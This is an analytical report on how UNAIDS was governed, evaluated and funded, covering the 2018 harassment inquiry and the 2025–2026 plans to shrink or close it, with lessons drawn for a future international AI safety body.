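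The agencies have most influence through the Committee of Cosponsoring Organizations. Their heads or deputies meet there to review the draft workplan and budget before these reach the board, so an agency can object to a proposal early and in a smaller group. The committee also checks whether each agency's HIV work fits the joint strategy, which in effect means that the agencies review one another.

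The agencies also choose the candidate for Executive Director by consensus, and the UN Secretary-General then makes the appointment. The board has authority over the Executive Director, but the founding rules give it no part in the selection. If an AI safety body copied this procedure, any of the agencies running the body could block a candidate who seemed likely to challenge that agency. Peter Piot, a Belgian microbiologist, was the first Executive Director and served until the end of 2008. The rules set no term limit, and UNAIDS had only three Executive Directors in its first 24 years.

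The secretariat, based in Geneva, works for the Executive Director. It prepares the strategy and the budget, collects data on the epidemic, campaigns for money and political support, and coordinates the cosponsors. Its staff may not take instructions from any government or outside authority.

### What WHO does for the secretariat

WHO lost its leadership of the UN's AIDS work but still administers UNAIDS. It holds the UNAIDS trust fund, which receives donors' money, and issues the secretariat's employment contracts. The Executive Director selects and dismisses staff and authorises spending, but must follow WHO's personnel and financial rules, adapted where UNAIDS has special needs. WHO may charge for its administrative work.

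The arrangement let UNAIDS open without first writing its own staff regulations or building a payroll office. A new AI programme could save time in the same way, perhaps with ITU as its host. But WHO both administers UNAIDS and is one of the 11 cosponsors whose work the secretariat coordinates. Its duties as administrator also do not include supervising the secretariat. Cronin and Kamioka found that WHO's governing body does not review how UNAIDS is run and that ECOSOC is interested mainly in UNAIDS's programmes, so only the board can supervise the secretariat. They judged that the board had not supervised it enough.

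### Dividing the work and the money

The 1994 outline said only that the programme would build on each agency's strengths. A later written agreement, the division of labour, sets out which agency leads on each part of the HIV response. It covers the advice UNAIDS gives to countries and is meant to prevent two agencies from offering the same help while another problem goes unattended. For instance, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) leads on HIV in prisons, and the refugee agency UNHCR and the World Food Programme lead in humanitarian emergencies.

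The agencies revised the agreement in 2018, and Cronin and Kamioka thought it a good way to make expectations clear. The agreement works by consent, so no rule obliges a lead agency to send someone to a country where it has no staff, and the secretariat often has to do the work instead.

The shared budget is now called the Unified Budget, Results and Accountability Framework (UBRAF). It sets out the results that UNAIDS expects, who should deliver them and how much core money each cosponsor and the secretariat will receive. At first the budget paid only for the secretariat's staff and activities, and the cosponsors' share was added later. Under the founders' design, donors would pay for global activities through the common budget, while each agency would raise money for its work in countries through its own channels. That money never went through the board, although country work was the programme's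 priority under the 1994 resolution.

In each country, the agencies were to meet in a "theme group" on HIV. The UN resident coordinator, the UN's most senior development official there, would set up the group, and in some countries a UNAIDS staff member would support its chair. UNDP expected the chair and this staff member to report to the Geneva secretariat through the resident coordinator, which would have kept the secretariat from running a separate chain of command.

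Theme groups brought the agencies' representatives together but did not merge their staff or plans. In the 2000s UNAIDS began forming joint UN teams on AIDS, in which staff from different agencies followed one programme. It also promoted the "Three Ones", the principles that everyone working on HIV in a country, including outside donors, should accept one plan, one national coordinating authority and one system for measuring results. At a London meeting in March 2005, Britain, the United States, France and UNAIDS set up a Global Task Team to put them into practice, according to UNAIDS's *The Global Task Team, a pathway to implement the Three Ones*.

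This was part of a wider effort to reform how UN agencies work together. The political scientist Olivier Nay used UNAIDS as a case study of that effort. In *Why administrative reforms in international organizations fall short*, Nay (2010) concluded that the reformers could not foresee or control the effects of the changes they started.

### Whether a cosponsor must carry out a board decision

Suppose the board wants more secondary schools to teach pupils about HIV, with UNESCO in the lead. The proposal first goes to the cosponsors' committee, where the head of UNESCO can ask for changes. It then goes to the board, where governments adopt it by consensus. Under the board's rules, the text must specify who will do the work, by when, at what cost and with whose money.

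The decision must then go to UNESCO's governing bodies. The head of UNESCO, as a member of the cosponsors' committee, is supposed to make sure they discuss it, and they may invite the UNAIDS secretariat to take part. If they agree, UNESCO's staff write the work into the agency's programme and take it to education ministries, usually alongside the other agencies in the country. If they refuse, or don't fund the work, the UNAIDS board can ask again.

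The 1994 outline gives the board "ultimate responsibility for all policy and budgetary matters" and expects the agencies to incorporate joint policies into their own programmes. In the memorandum, the agencies also agree that their global activities on HIV shall fit within the UNAIDS workplan. Read alone, these passages from the founding texts might suggest that UNESCO has to comply.

Two other passages, however, suggest that the board's power over the agencies is limited. ECOSOC's July 1995 resolution, which the UNAIDS handbook reprints, empowers the board "to make recommendations" to the cosponsors about their activities. In the memorandum, the agencies promise to adopt joint policies only "subject to their governance processes". UNESCO, for example, has promised to cooperate, but its own member states decide what that involves. The memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that does less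 than the board asked.

The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) reached the same conclusion in 2007, finding that neither the secretariat nor the board had any "controlling organizational authority" over the cosponsors. Cronin and Kamioka repeated the finding in 2019 and added that the founders' idea of co-ownership was never fully realised. Some cosponsors' boards did not regularly discuss HIV or approve a specific budget for it, so a decision by the UNAIDS board might not reach the people who could act on it.

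The board influences cosponsors mainly through money, since it approves each one's share of the core budget. Under principles the board endorsed in 2004, a cosponsor must spend more of its own money on HIV, at global and regional level, than it receives from the core budget. The rule sensibly keeps out agencies that only want a grant, but it also limits the board's influence, because an agency in good standing can lose its whole share and still keep more than half of its HIV budget at those levels.

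Governments could in theory close this gap, because many of them sit on several of these boards. A government that supports a decision at UNAIDS could tell its delegates at UNESCO to support it too. But UNAIDS delegates come mostly from foreign and health ministries, while education ministries have more influence at UNESCO, and these ministries may want different things.

An AI programme built on these rules would have the same difficulty with any task that an agency or its members found unwelcome. It would also be slow, because a decision that needs approval from the joint board and then from an agency's own board has to wait for two sets of meetings. A developer could release several new models in that time.

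### What the NGO seats gave communities

UNAIDS was the first UN organisation to reserve seats for NGOs on its governing board, according to the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation. Three of the five delegates come from developing countries, and two from rich countries or countries that were moving away from communist rule. The NGOs choose the delegates and the board formally approves them. No organisation may serve for more than three years. UNAIDS pays for delegates to travel to meetings, so small groups can afford to take part.

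The terms governments adopted in 1995 allowed NGO delegates to the UNAIDS board to speak but gave them "no negotiating role" and no part in formal decisions, and said that the arrangement should not set a precedent. In practice, delegates can now propose text for decisions, sit on the board's committees and help to set its agenda through the bureau. Because the board nearly always works by consensus, a delegate with a good argument and the support of one or two governments may achieve more than the formal rules suggest. The arrangement also became a precedent of a kind, since UNAIDS credits its board with influencing the design of the Global Fund and Gavi.

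For people living with HIV, the seats meant that governments had to discuss policies on sex work, drug use or access to treatment in front of the people affected. Agency staff told the inspectors, Cronin and Kamioka, that they valued this, and the inspectors called the NGOs' role good practice. But the seats gave communities no control over money and no place on the cosponsors' own boards, which decide much of the spending. More than a decade after the launch, a report by a group of health experts, *UNAIDS* (Levine, Woods and colleagues, 2009), still recommended making the board more representative of the people most affected.

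### From 185 staff to more than 900

In 1995 the planners expected the secretariat to have 185 staff and at most 50 country offices. By 2010 it had more than 900 staff. In 2018 it had 680 staff, still about as many as ITU, and 78 country offices.

The secretariat probably grew mainly because the response to HIV grew. In the early 2000s, drugs that keep people with HIV alive became available in poorer countries, and large new donors appeared, including the Global Fund and the US government's AIDS programme, PEPFAR. Governments needed plans, data and technical advice to use this money well, and the secretariat helped to provide them. Contributions to UNAIDS were also rising, which paid for the extra posts. Much of the growth was outside headquarters, and by 2013 the secretariat had based 70% of its staff outside Geneva.

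The secretariat also chose to do more. Levine and colleagues describe UNAIDS as having no mandate of its own beyond coordinating the UN's work and building a wider response, but it interpreted that role broadly. It gathered and published information about the epidemic and became a prominent campaigner for AIDS funding. Gaps left by the cosponsors may also have added to its work, but most of the evidence for this comes from after the funding crisis of 2015 and 2016, so it better explains why the secretariat stayed large than why it grew. Nobody seems to have worked out how many posts each cause accounts for.

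The number of cosponsors grew for partly similar reasons. The UN's drug control programme, now part of UNODC, joined in 1999, followed by the International Labour Organization in 2001, the World Food Programme in 2003, UNHCR in 2004 and UN Women in 2012. Each worked on a part of the epidemic that the original six did not fully cover, such as infection through shared needles, discrimination at work, or the needs of refugees. Joining also gave an agency a seat on the board and a claim on the shared budget.

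The existing cosponsors had to approve each new one unanimously. The 2004 principles added further requirements, including that an agency set aside at least $4 million of its own money for HIV and run HIV activities in at least 40% of the countries where it worked. These requirements were meant to test an agency's commitment to work on HIV, and they did not limit the number of cosponsors. Each new cosponsor brought UNAIDS more expertise but also became another member whose agreement the cosponsors' committee needed to nominate an Executive Director.

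All 11 agencies were still cosponsors in 2026, while the board was reviewing the programme's future. A high-level panel had already recommended a smaller secretariat and fewer cosponsors with access to core funds, according to a Devex report carried by EATG, a European network of HIV activists.

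## UNAIDS: what the evaluations found about overlap, rivalry and results

Outside evaluators have examined UNAIDS every few years since 2001. They found that its agencies cooperated fairly well in many countries but quarrelled at headquarters over money and roles, and that the board left the secretariat largely unsupervised. None of them could determine how much UNAIDS had done to slow the epidemic. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because one consultancy, Itad, led three of the evaluations, and the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) wrote two of the other reports.

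### The evaluations of 2002 and 2009

For the five-year evaluation of 2002, Itad worked with the Royal Tropical Institute in the Netherlands, staff of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and six regional partners. The team read documents, interviewed staff and visited 10 countries. According to Itad's *First and Second Independent Evaluation of UNAIDS*, a short account of both studies, UNAIDS had created a new and clear global mandate on HIV, with objectives that people could use to hold international leaders to account. Coordination had helped the agencies agree on policy at global level but had worked less well inside countries.

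The second independent evaluation, covering 2002 to 2008, had a similar design. Itad and another firm, HLSP, organised it around 12 sets of questions and visited 12 countries. The published papers also include a visit to the Pacific region. UNAIDS released the final report in 2009, with separate annexes on governance, the division of labour and the running of the secretariat. The evaluators thought UNAIDS had adapted to a changing epidemic and found new partners. They made 24 recommendations to make the programme more focused, flexible and accountable, and the board adopted most of them. One result was the first full strategic plan, which the board approved in 2010, nearly 15 years after UNAIDS opened.

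The evaluators also criticised the board for failing to hold the secretariat and its Executive Director to account. The board set up a task force on governance and then revised its rules, but Cronin and Kamioka found that the new rules did little to address this problem. Yet the board's own chair worried at the time that it was micromanaging the secretariat. In June 2009 Michel Sidibé, who had succeeded Piot as Executive Director that year, welcomed the chair's comments and promised to help the board "lighten its procedures".

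### Overlap and rivalry

A written division of labour can prevent duplication and still leave gaps. The Global Review Panel (2017), which examined the future of the joint programme, wrote in a consultation paper that UNAIDS's division of labour could sometimes hinder technical support in key areas. This might happen if the lead agency on HIV in prisons had no staff in a country and the other agencies held back because prisons were not their responsibility. The panel added that headquarters made nearly all decisions about core funding, and that the agencies did not always coordinate where they placed their staff.

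After the panel's review, UNAIDS introduced "country envelopes" in 71 countries for 2018 and 2019. These are sums of core money that the cosponsors in a country share out under a joint plan. Cronin and Kamioka heard that the envelopes had worked well in some places, but that the sums were small and took the agencies a lot of effort to administer. They also found that headquarters staff did not fully appreciate what the envelopes did for country offices.

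The two inspectors interviewed staff at the secretariat and all 11 cosponsors. They concluded that the most serious rift was between the secretariat and the cosponsors, who disagreed about how UNAIDS was performing, what it should become and how many staff it would need. Cosponsors cited the 2018 division of labour as something that worked. Secretariat staff said it worked only where the cosponsors had enough people and enough interest. Both could be right, because naming a lead agency does not fund the staff to do the work.

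Changes in funding worsened the rivalry between the secretariat and the cosponsors. Between the 2014–2015 and 2018–2019 budgets, the cosponsors' share of core funding fell by about half, while the secretariat's fell by a tenth. Differences in rank also caused friction. In 2017, about 4% of secretariat staff held the senior director grade, compared with 1.4% at WHO. UN staff are conscious of hierarchy, so a UNAIDS official who outranks other agencies' representatives may find it harder to coordinate them as equals. The inspectors also noticed that board delegates spoke of "the secretariat and the co-sponsors" and seldom of one joint programme.

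Itad returned to the subject in UNAIDS's *Independent Evaluation of the UN system response to AIDS in 2016–2019* (2020), which tested 10 hypotheses about whether UNAIDS was doing the right things, in the right ways, with the right results. The evaluators thought the division of labour matched the agencies' mandates, but described it as "political, continuously debated and regularly revised". Most of the cosponsor staff they interviewed thought the secretariat took too much of the core money. Cosponsors were also losing their HIV specialists while facing more demands for reports. The shared budget, which might have settled some of these disputes, gave little guidance on what to drop when money ran short.

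Some of the overlap was with organisations outside the UN. The Global Fund and PEPFAR gave countries technical advice and influenced policy as well as paying for treatment. The evaluators found that the shared budget accounted for their role as funders but not their other roles. A health ministry might therefore have received advice on the same subject from WHO, the UNAIDS secretariat and the donor paying for the drugs, which no division of labour among UN agencies could have prevented.

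The pattern of coordination in UNAIDS seems to have reversed between 2002 and 2020. The early evaluators saw better coordination at global level than in countries, while those of 2019 and 2020 saw the opposite. Part of the reason may be that UNAIDS had moved most of its staff out of Geneva and formed joint teams in countries. A few colleagues in one capital can also divide up tasks more easily than agency headquarters can divide up a shrinking budget. Neither explanation has been properly tested, and the quality of the country teams still varied with the willingness of each agency's local office to cooperate. The pattern is discouraging for an AI safety body, which would test models and write standards mostly at headquarters, where the later evaluators found UNAIDS's coordination weaker.

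### A board that did not supervise

The JIU's review was most critical of the board. Cronin and Kamioka wrote that at least four earlier assessments had pointed out the board's neglect of oversight: Itad's evaluations of 2002 and 2009, the JIU's own report of 2007 and a 2018 inquiry into harassment.

Under its rules, the board is the governing body on "all programmatic issues", and the inspectors thought this wording might have encouraged the view that the secretariat's management was outside its remit. The board mostly "took note" of what the secretariat had done, or asked it to do things it had already planned. One delegate told the inspectors that the board felt like "a stakeholder engagement exercise instead of a real oversight body". Under the prevailing interpretation of the rules, the board could not meet without the Executive Director or the Director's representative present, so it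 could not discuss the Director's performance in private.

The board also received much of its information from the people it was supposed to supervise. The secretariat's directors of finance and human resources presented the auditors' findings and the misconduct figures. The external auditor had never addressed the board or met the Executive Director. WHO supplied the internal auditors, who covered about three of the 78 country offices a year. At that rate, visiting them all would have taken 26 years. The ethics office, which handled calls to the misconduct hotline, consisted of one person.

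UNAIDS also had no independent oversight committee, a small group of outside experts who read audit and ethics reports and tell a board what deserves its attention. Only four of the other organisations that the JIU covered lacked one. The IAEA was among them, so the gap is not unique to joint programmes. All 11 cosponsors, however, had their own committees.

The founders had chosen light governance because they wanted to start quickly and expected a small secretariat that would rely on the agencies for most of the work. The secretariat outgrew that plan, but its supervision did not change to match. Shared ownership probably made the neglect easier to overlook, since governments, cosponsors, WHO and the Secretary-General each had some connection with the secretariat and could each assume that someone else was supervising it.

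### The harassment crisis of 2018

The secretariat's staff association had surveyed its members every year since 2011 and told the board about harassment. In its 2018 survey, 58% of the 465 respondents had experienced ill-treatment by supervisors or colleagues at least once, and 43% had experienced abuse of authority. Eighteen people, or just under 4%, reported sexual harassment in the previous 12 months. Few victims complained officially, mainly because they did not expect anything to happen and feared retaliation. Figures collected by Cronin and Kamioka show 11 formal allegations of misconduct from 2012 to 2017.

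The board paid closer attention once the matter became public. Critics accused Sidibé and UNAIDS of mishandling allegations of sexual assault against a former deputy executive director. Sidibé then called for an independent inquiry in February 2018, according to an AFP report in Business Standard, *UNAIDS plagued by 'failed' leadership*. The board agreed in June, and a panel of four experts led by the lawyer Gillian Triggs began work at the end of July.

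UNAIDS's *Report on the work of the Independent Expert Panel* (2018) describes 70 interviews, 33 written submissions and a survey that drew 412 responses, from about 60% of the staff. At headquarters, only about a quarter of respondents thought the working culture effectively prevented harassment and abuse, compared with about half in other offices. Among those who had reported misconduct, 14% were satisfied with the result, and 26% had received only an acknowledgement. Most respondents thought the written policies were adequate, but several told the panel that managers did not follow them.

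The panel concluded that the way UNAIDS was governed had produced "a vacuum of accountability". The Executive Director had the final say over appointments, promotions and transfers, and controlled most of what the board heard. The panel praised Sidibé as a brave and effective advocate for people at risk of HIV, especially in Africa. But it held him responsible for a culture of favouritism in which harassers could expect protection, and wrote that he had accepted no responsibility for it.

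The survey may overstate staff criticism, because half of those who answered had worked at UNAIDS for more than 10 years, compared with 28% of all staff, and long-serving staff were more critical. The panel also did not investigate individual cases, so it could not establish what any particular person did. But the survey's results agreed with seven years of staff surveys, and when the panel looked for evidence that management had confronted misconduct, it found little beyond what Sidibé offered.

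Several bodies could have acted earlier, but none had a clear duty to do so:

- The Secretary-General appointed the Executive Director, but no agreement required him to review how the secretariat was run.
- The board had formal authority over the Executive Director, but no procedure for judging his performance or dealing with a complaint against him.
- The cosponsors had nominated him, and had no defined role in supervising him afterwards.
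- WHO investigated complaints from UNAIDS staff, but its own governing body did not supervise UNAIDS.

The panel recommended that the board and the Secretary-General put in writing what each is responsible for. It also recommended that an outside body receive complaints and that a board committee oversee staff matters.

Even the report's release caused a dispute. The panel had submitted it to the board's bureau on 19 November, and the board had promised to publish it on 3 December. That day the campaign group AIDS-Free World alleged in *UNAIDS Suppressing Independent Report into Sex Abuse, Mismanagement* (2018) that the agency's leaders were trying to hold it back. UNAIDS (2018) answered two days later that board members now had the report and that the voting members would decide when to release it more widely. The UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation, which represents NGOs on the board, asked for its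 immediate release in *Call to immediately release the Independent Expert Panel's (IEP) Report*. The governments then voted to publish the report, and it came out on 7 December.

The panel had no confidence in the existing leadership and asked the board to decide whether Sidibé could stay. The Secretary-General's spokesperson responded by encouraging journalists to read Sidibé's own press release, which campaigners attacked in Tuck Magazine's *What will it take for the UN Secretary-General to fire the Head* (2018). On 13 December UNAIDS announced that Sidibé would leave the following June, according to healthnews.ng's *Systematic bullying abuse and sexual harassment at UNAIDS* (2018). His permanent successor was not due to start until November 2019, almost a year after the panel reported.

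The board remained unsure of its powers. At a special session in March 2019, its legal adviser told members that they could not write directly to the Secretary-General about matters affecting the wider UN system and would have to go through ECOSOC. Some members still regarded closer supervision of the secretariat as "overreach". Cronin and Kamioka disagreed, arguing that ECOSOC's existing resolutions already gave the board the authority it needed. They put the cost of the misconduct cases at nearly $1.3 million over 2018 and 2019, including legal fees and new management practices but not the time staff and board members lost.

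Suppose an inspector at an AI safety body complained that the director had softened a report on a powerful company's model. Under the UNAIDS arrangements of 2018, the complaint would have gone to an ethics officer inside the director's management structure, or to WHO investigators with no authority over how UNAIDS was run. The governments on the board might have learned of it only from the press.

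### What UNAIDS put right

In UNAIDS's *Management Response to the Report of the Joint Inspection Unit* (2019), the new Executive Director accepted most of the inspectors' criticisms but left decisions about the board's own role to the board. She objected mainly to a remark that the response to HIV now showed less urgency than in the 1990s. She pointed out that 1.7 million people had caught the virus in 2018 and that infections were rising in several regions. This is a fair point about the epidemic, but it does not answer the complaint about oversight. The harassment panel had heard repeatedly that UNAIDS owed its flexible way of working to the health emergency, and it thought this flexibility had helped to weaken due process. Governments worried about AI may also want to start quickly and postpone setting up audits and complaints procedures.

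A year later, UNAIDS's *Update on the Implementation of the Recommendations of the UN Joint Inspection* (2020) reported more progress on the secretariat's procedures than on the board's powers.

| What the inspectors wanted | Position in November 2020 |
|---|---|
| Board rules that make its duty of oversight explicit | A working group had drafted an annex for the board to approve |
| An independent oversight committee | The working group recommended one and had drafted its terms of reference |
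| A regular board item on audits and ethics, with independent speakers | In place since June; the external auditor had addressed the board |
| A fully independent ethics office | A separate office, but still reporting to the Executive Director through the chief of staff |
| An in-house legal adviser | UNAIDS had written a job description but not created the post |
| More internal audits | Under discussion with WHO |
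| One senior official to rebuild relations with the cosponsors | Rejected; managers preferred several points of contact |

The rejection in the last row stands out because the inspectors considered the rift with the cosponsors to be the programme's most serious. The secretariat could reform its own office alone, but improving the relationship required the cosponsors' agreement and probably more money.

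Donor governments reached a similar conclusion through MOPAN. For its assessment of 2015 and 2016, MOPAN (2017) hired a consultancy to survey partners, review documents and conduct interviews. The organisations being assessed helped choose whom to survey, which may have favoured friendly respondents. Even so, the assessors criticised UNAIDS for lacking operational plans and independent evaluation. In 2019, UNAIDS set up an evaluation office whose director reports to the board.

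MOPAN's next assessment covered 2016 to March 2021. According to Aidspan's *MOPAN assessment of UNAIDS Secretariat*, the secretariat had made progress in most of the five areas the previous assessors had identified, including financial planning, transparency at the top and evaluation. But the assessors judged that UNAIDS and its secretariat were in a worse situation than in 2016, despite achievements in areas the secretariat directly controlled.

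These two judgements are compatible. MOPAN describes the secretariat as responsible for the whole joint programme's functioning, accountability and full funding. The secretariat has no authority over the agencies that do much of the work or the governments that pay for it. Its own management could therefore improve while the programme declined.

### What the programme did and what happened to the epidemic

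According to its evaluators, UNAIDS gathered data on who was catching HIV and where, proposed targets, wrote guidance and campaigned for money. It also helped governments plan and brought officials together with the people most affected. Itad's 2020 evaluation of UNAIDS reported ample anecdotal evidence that this work had changed how countries responded to HIV. Interviewees said that governments trusted the UN with politically sensitive subjects, and that a joint appeal on human rights carried more weight than one from a single agency.

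New infections in 2018 were 16% lower than in 2010, mostly because they fell by 28% in eastern and southern Africa. They rose by 29% in eastern Europe and central Asia, by 10% in the Middle East and North Africa, and by 7% in Latin America, according to the UNAIDS management response. About 160,000 children caught HIV in 2018, four times the target. National laws, health services and money probably mattered more than UNAIDS in both southern Africa and eastern Europe, and a critic could ask why UNAIDS should get credit for the improvement in the first region but no blame for the deterioration in the second.

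UNAIDS also accounted for only a small part of the money spent on HIV. Governments gave it about $206 million in 2018, and the cosponsors committed another $300 million for work on HIV. PEPFAR alone was spending about $6.5 billion a year, part of it through the Global Fund. UNAIDS meant its core money to have a large effect by changing how others spent theirs. This makes the effect hard to measure, because the visible results are reported by others as their own.

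When several organisations contribute to a fall in HIV infections, an evaluator cannot divide the credit between them without a comparable case in which UNAIDS was absent. Suppose infections are rising in a country among people who inject drugs. The UNAIDS secretariat spots the trend in its data, UNODC persuades the interior ministry to allow clean-needle programmes, WHO writes the guidelines, the Global Fund pays, and a local charity hands out the needles. If infections then fall, each organisation can reasonably claim a part in it, and the programme might have failed if any one of them had been missing.

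The programme's own measurements were of little help in judging its results. By 2018 UNAIDS had met or exceeded 80% of the milestones it had set for 2019 in its shared budget. But the indicators measured what happened in each country regardless of the cause, so they could have improved even if UNAIDS had contributed nothing. Itad's team also doubted the validity of some of the data. They could not separate the secretariat's contribution from that of any single cosponsor, and earlier evaluations of the agencies' HIV work had not tried to.

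The evaluators could make only one comparison, between the countries on which UNAIDS concentrated its efforts and the rest, and they found no real difference in progress. This is weak evidence against the programme because UNAIDS had chosen the 30 countries with the heaviest epidemics, where progress may have been harder.

Organisations that pay for treatment also find it hard to show which results are due to them. The Global Fund publishes estimates of the lives saved by the programmes it supports. *Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives* points out that other donors, governments and patients also pay for those programmes. Patients taking HIV drugs could count towards the total if, among other conditions, the Global Fund had spent at least $50 million on HIV in their country over three years, even where others paid much of the cost. The Global Fund could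 at least start by counting patients, whereas UNAIDS mainly supplied advice, data and persuasion and had no obvious equivalent to count.

Itad's team thought that UNAIDS's failure to show results was a key reason it struggled to raise money, since donors could not see what their contributions achieved. The team recommended indicators of what the UN itself had done. An AI safety body would need similar indicators from the start, because its greatest successes would be preventing disasters, which is hard to demonstrate. It could count the dangerous faults that its tests revealed and check whether developers fixed them. This would not prove that the world was safer, but it would give governments more to judge the body by than the absence of a catastrophe.

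### Whether other programmes should copy UNAIDS

Despite all their criticism, Cronin and Kamioka thought that UNAIDS's division of labour, joint country teams, country envelopes and seats for NGOs could be copied for other issues that cut across UN agencies, such as gender and climate change. Several UN resident coordinators agreed. One cosponsor's representative thought UNAIDS had succeeded because it divided tasks clearly, unlike other inter-agency groups.

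These witnesses had direct experience of the programme, but many also worked for agencies that received money from it. Their support is more convincing because they also criticised the programme in the same interviews. Some cosponsors warned the inspectors against overstating the benefits, and one said that reports from the field were good in some countries and bad in others. The inspectors themselves said that UNAIDS would have to improve cooperation at every level before others could treat it as a good model. The secretariat's management response quoted the praise but left out this condition.

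Most of the features the evaluations recommended are ways of working that agencies could adopt without a joint board or a large secretariat. For example, ITU, UNESCO and WHO could agree now on which of them should advise governments about AI in hospitals. The features that served UNAIDS badly, such as co-ownership without authority and a board unsure of its duties, are part of the structure of a joint programme and would be harder to leave out.

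Itad's team found that by 2020 UNAIDS stakeholders were increasingly questioning the value of cosponsorship after 2030. Critics argued that agencies remained cosponsors whether or not they were still able and willing to contribute.

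## UNAIDS: money, the plan to close it and the board's refusal

UNAIDS depends on voluntary contributions, most of them from about ten governments. When donors cut their aid in 2025, the secretariat planned to reduce its staff by more than half. That September, the UN Secretary-General proposed closing the programme by the end of 2026. The board refused in October 2026 and chose to keep a much smaller secretariat. ECOSOC has the final decision and does not seem to have announced it by early December.

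### The shared budget

The secretariat spends most of donors' core funding and passes the rest to the cosponsors, which also pay for HIV work from their own budgets.

The shared budget was $127 million for 1996 and 1997, when it covered only the secretariat. According to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, income peaked at $577 million in 2008–2009, and spending peaked at $605 million in 2010–2011. In 2018, 28 governments contributed, and ten of them supplied 90% of the core funds.

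UNAIDS relies on so few donors that a policy change in one or two countries can disrupt its whole budget, and the smaller donors give too little to fill the gap. In 2016 it raised less than 75% of its shared budget. The inspectors blamed this mainly on changing priorities in donor countries, which hurt other UN organisations too. But they also called UNAIDS's fundraising strategy unrealistic and overly ambitious, and in 2019 the budget still exceeded income. Setting a budget too high postpones the argument over who should go without. UNAIDS had that argument after 2015, and the cosponsors lost funding.

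### Who bore the cuts after 2015

The board changed the core allocations through decisions in October 2015 and June 2017.

| Core allocation | 2014–2015 | 2018–2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosponsors | $175 million | $88 million | −50% |
| Secretariat | $310 million | $280 million | −10% |
| Both | $485 million | $368 million | −24% |
| Secretariat's part of the total | 64% | 76% | |

The cosponsors lost $87 million and the secretariat $30 million, so the cosponsors bore about three quarters of the cut.

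There was a case for protecting the secretariat, which has no general budget, whereas WHO or UNICEF can pay for some HIV work out of its own. The secretariat still cut its staff by 13% in 2016 and 2017 and reassigned about 120 people. But the funding cuts also weakened the cosponsors, the agencies that were supposed to carry out most of the programme. The inspectors wrote that without them it would no longer be a joint programme. Most cosponsors told the inspectors that they had significantly reduced the number of staff working on HIV, and many replaced separate HIV units with staff who dealt with HIV alongside other duties.

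### How much influence the core money bought

A rough calculation shows how little influence over the cosponsors the board was likely to buy with core money. The cosponsors' $88 million for 2018–2019 comes to about $44 million a year. In 2018 they committed $300 million of their own money to HIV. Core money was therefore about 13% of the total:

$44 million ÷ ($44 million + $300 million) ≈ 0.13

A typical cosponsor that defied the board and lost its entire allocation would still have had about seven eighths of its HIV money.

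The figure is approximate because it compares half of a two-year allocation with one year's commitments, and neither is the same as money spent. The inspectors left the World Bank out of their financial data because the Bank had changed its methods over the years and its figures were not comparable with those of the other cosponsors. Including the Bank's own HIV money would lower the 13%. The share could also be higher, because the inspectors give the whole core budget for 2018–2019 as $484 million, which is $116 million more than the two allocations in the table. Even if the cosponsors had received all of the extra $116 million, core money would have made up only about a quarter of the total. The average also hides differences between agencies, since a grant that would matter little to UNICEF might pay for most of a smaller agency's HIV team.

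Core money did matter for staffing, because it was easier to spend on specialists than the cosponsors' own $300 million. That money was largely in their programme budgets, where much of it was probably committed to particular projects. This difference may be why the agencies cut HIV staff when core money fell. So the board could make it harder for an agency to keep its experts, but the core sums were too small to make an agency take on work that its own members opposed.

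An AI programme would have the same problem if its agencies supplied most of the money. Suppose the programme gave ITU $3 million a year, while ITU spent $20 million of its own on AI. If the joint board then asked ITU to test a model built by one of ITU's corporate members, ITU could refuse and lose 13% of its AI budget, which some of its members might prefer to running the test.

### The 2025 collapse and the two-phase plan

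UNAIDS had begun to review its structure before its money ran short. UNAIDS's *Terms of Reference* (2026), a paper that the board's bureau wrote for a later working group, traces the review to December 2023, when the board asked for a new operating model. Winnie Byanyima, Executive Director since 2019, and the head of the International Labour Organization then convened a High-Level Panel. It held five formal meetings, four online and one over two days in Lilongwe, Malawi, as UNAIDS records in the panel's report. The panel heard from NGOs, people living with HIV, agency staff and others. Its conveners ran the secretariat and one of the cosponsors, which limited its independence.

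In January 2025 the United States, the largest donor to HIV programmes, froze most of its foreign aid, and several European governments were also cutting theirs. Devex's *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls* (2025) reports that the UNAIDS secretariat responded with a plan to cut its staff by 55% and move most of the remaining staff out of Geneva. The review of UNAIDS's design now also had to consider what the programme could still afford.

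In June 2025 the board approved a two-phase plan based on the panel's recommendations. In the first phase, the secretariat would lose more than half its staff and drop many of its activities. It would focus on four functions: leadership and advocacy, convening and coordination, accountability through data and targets, and work with communities. The number of lead cosponsors would fall from 11 to six, and the number of countries with a UNAIDS presence from 84 to 54, according to DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans*.

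In the second, vaguer phase, UNAIDS would review the new model by June 2027, and the board would then decide, subject to ECOSOC, how to move the programme further into the wider UN system. The paper before the board went further and said that UNAIDS "eventually plans to close down", as Devex's *Will UNAIDS sunset by 2030?* reported. A small hub might remain to coordinate the HIV response, hosted by one of the cosponsors, the UN Development Coordination Office or another international body. Three months before the Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS, its own leaders had suggested closure, though not until about 2030.

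Reactions to that date were mixed, according to a Devex report carried by EATG. Some wanted the secretariat to shrink further immediately because of its poor finances. A staff association representative regretted that cosponsors were among those suggesting it should close. During the budget cuts, the secretariat's share of core funding had grown to three quarters, which makes the cosponsors' view easier to understand.

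ECOSOC considered the plan in July and adopted a resolution by consensus. The UNAIDS communications manager told DevelopmentAid that ECOSOC had "affirmed" the board's plan. The bureau's own paper says only that ECOSOC "formally noted" it, and noting a decision in a UN resolution does not mean approving it. The plan therefore had less support from ECOSOC than UNAIDS suggested when it came under attack two months later.

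### The proposal to close UNAIDS in 2026

Guterres had launched UN80, a reform and savings initiative for the whole UN system, in March 2025. In September he published structural proposals, including one to "sunset" (close) UNAIDS by the end of 2026. Other UN development bodies would take over its expertise in 2027. On that timetable, the programme could have closed before anyone else was ready to do its work.

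The proposal surprised the secretariat's leaders, who had consulted the UN80 team while drafting their own plan. Angeli Achrekar, the deputy executive director, called it "a big shock", according to National Herald's *Global alarm as UN proposes shutting UNAids by end of 2026*. The board's bureau discussed the proposal on 22 September. In a statement that UNAIDS (2025) issued three days later, the bureau complained that the UN80 report did not reflect recent board and ECOSOC decisions, and that this had confused donors and civil society. It added that the proposals were non-binding and the governing bodies would decide, and said the Secretary-General agreed.

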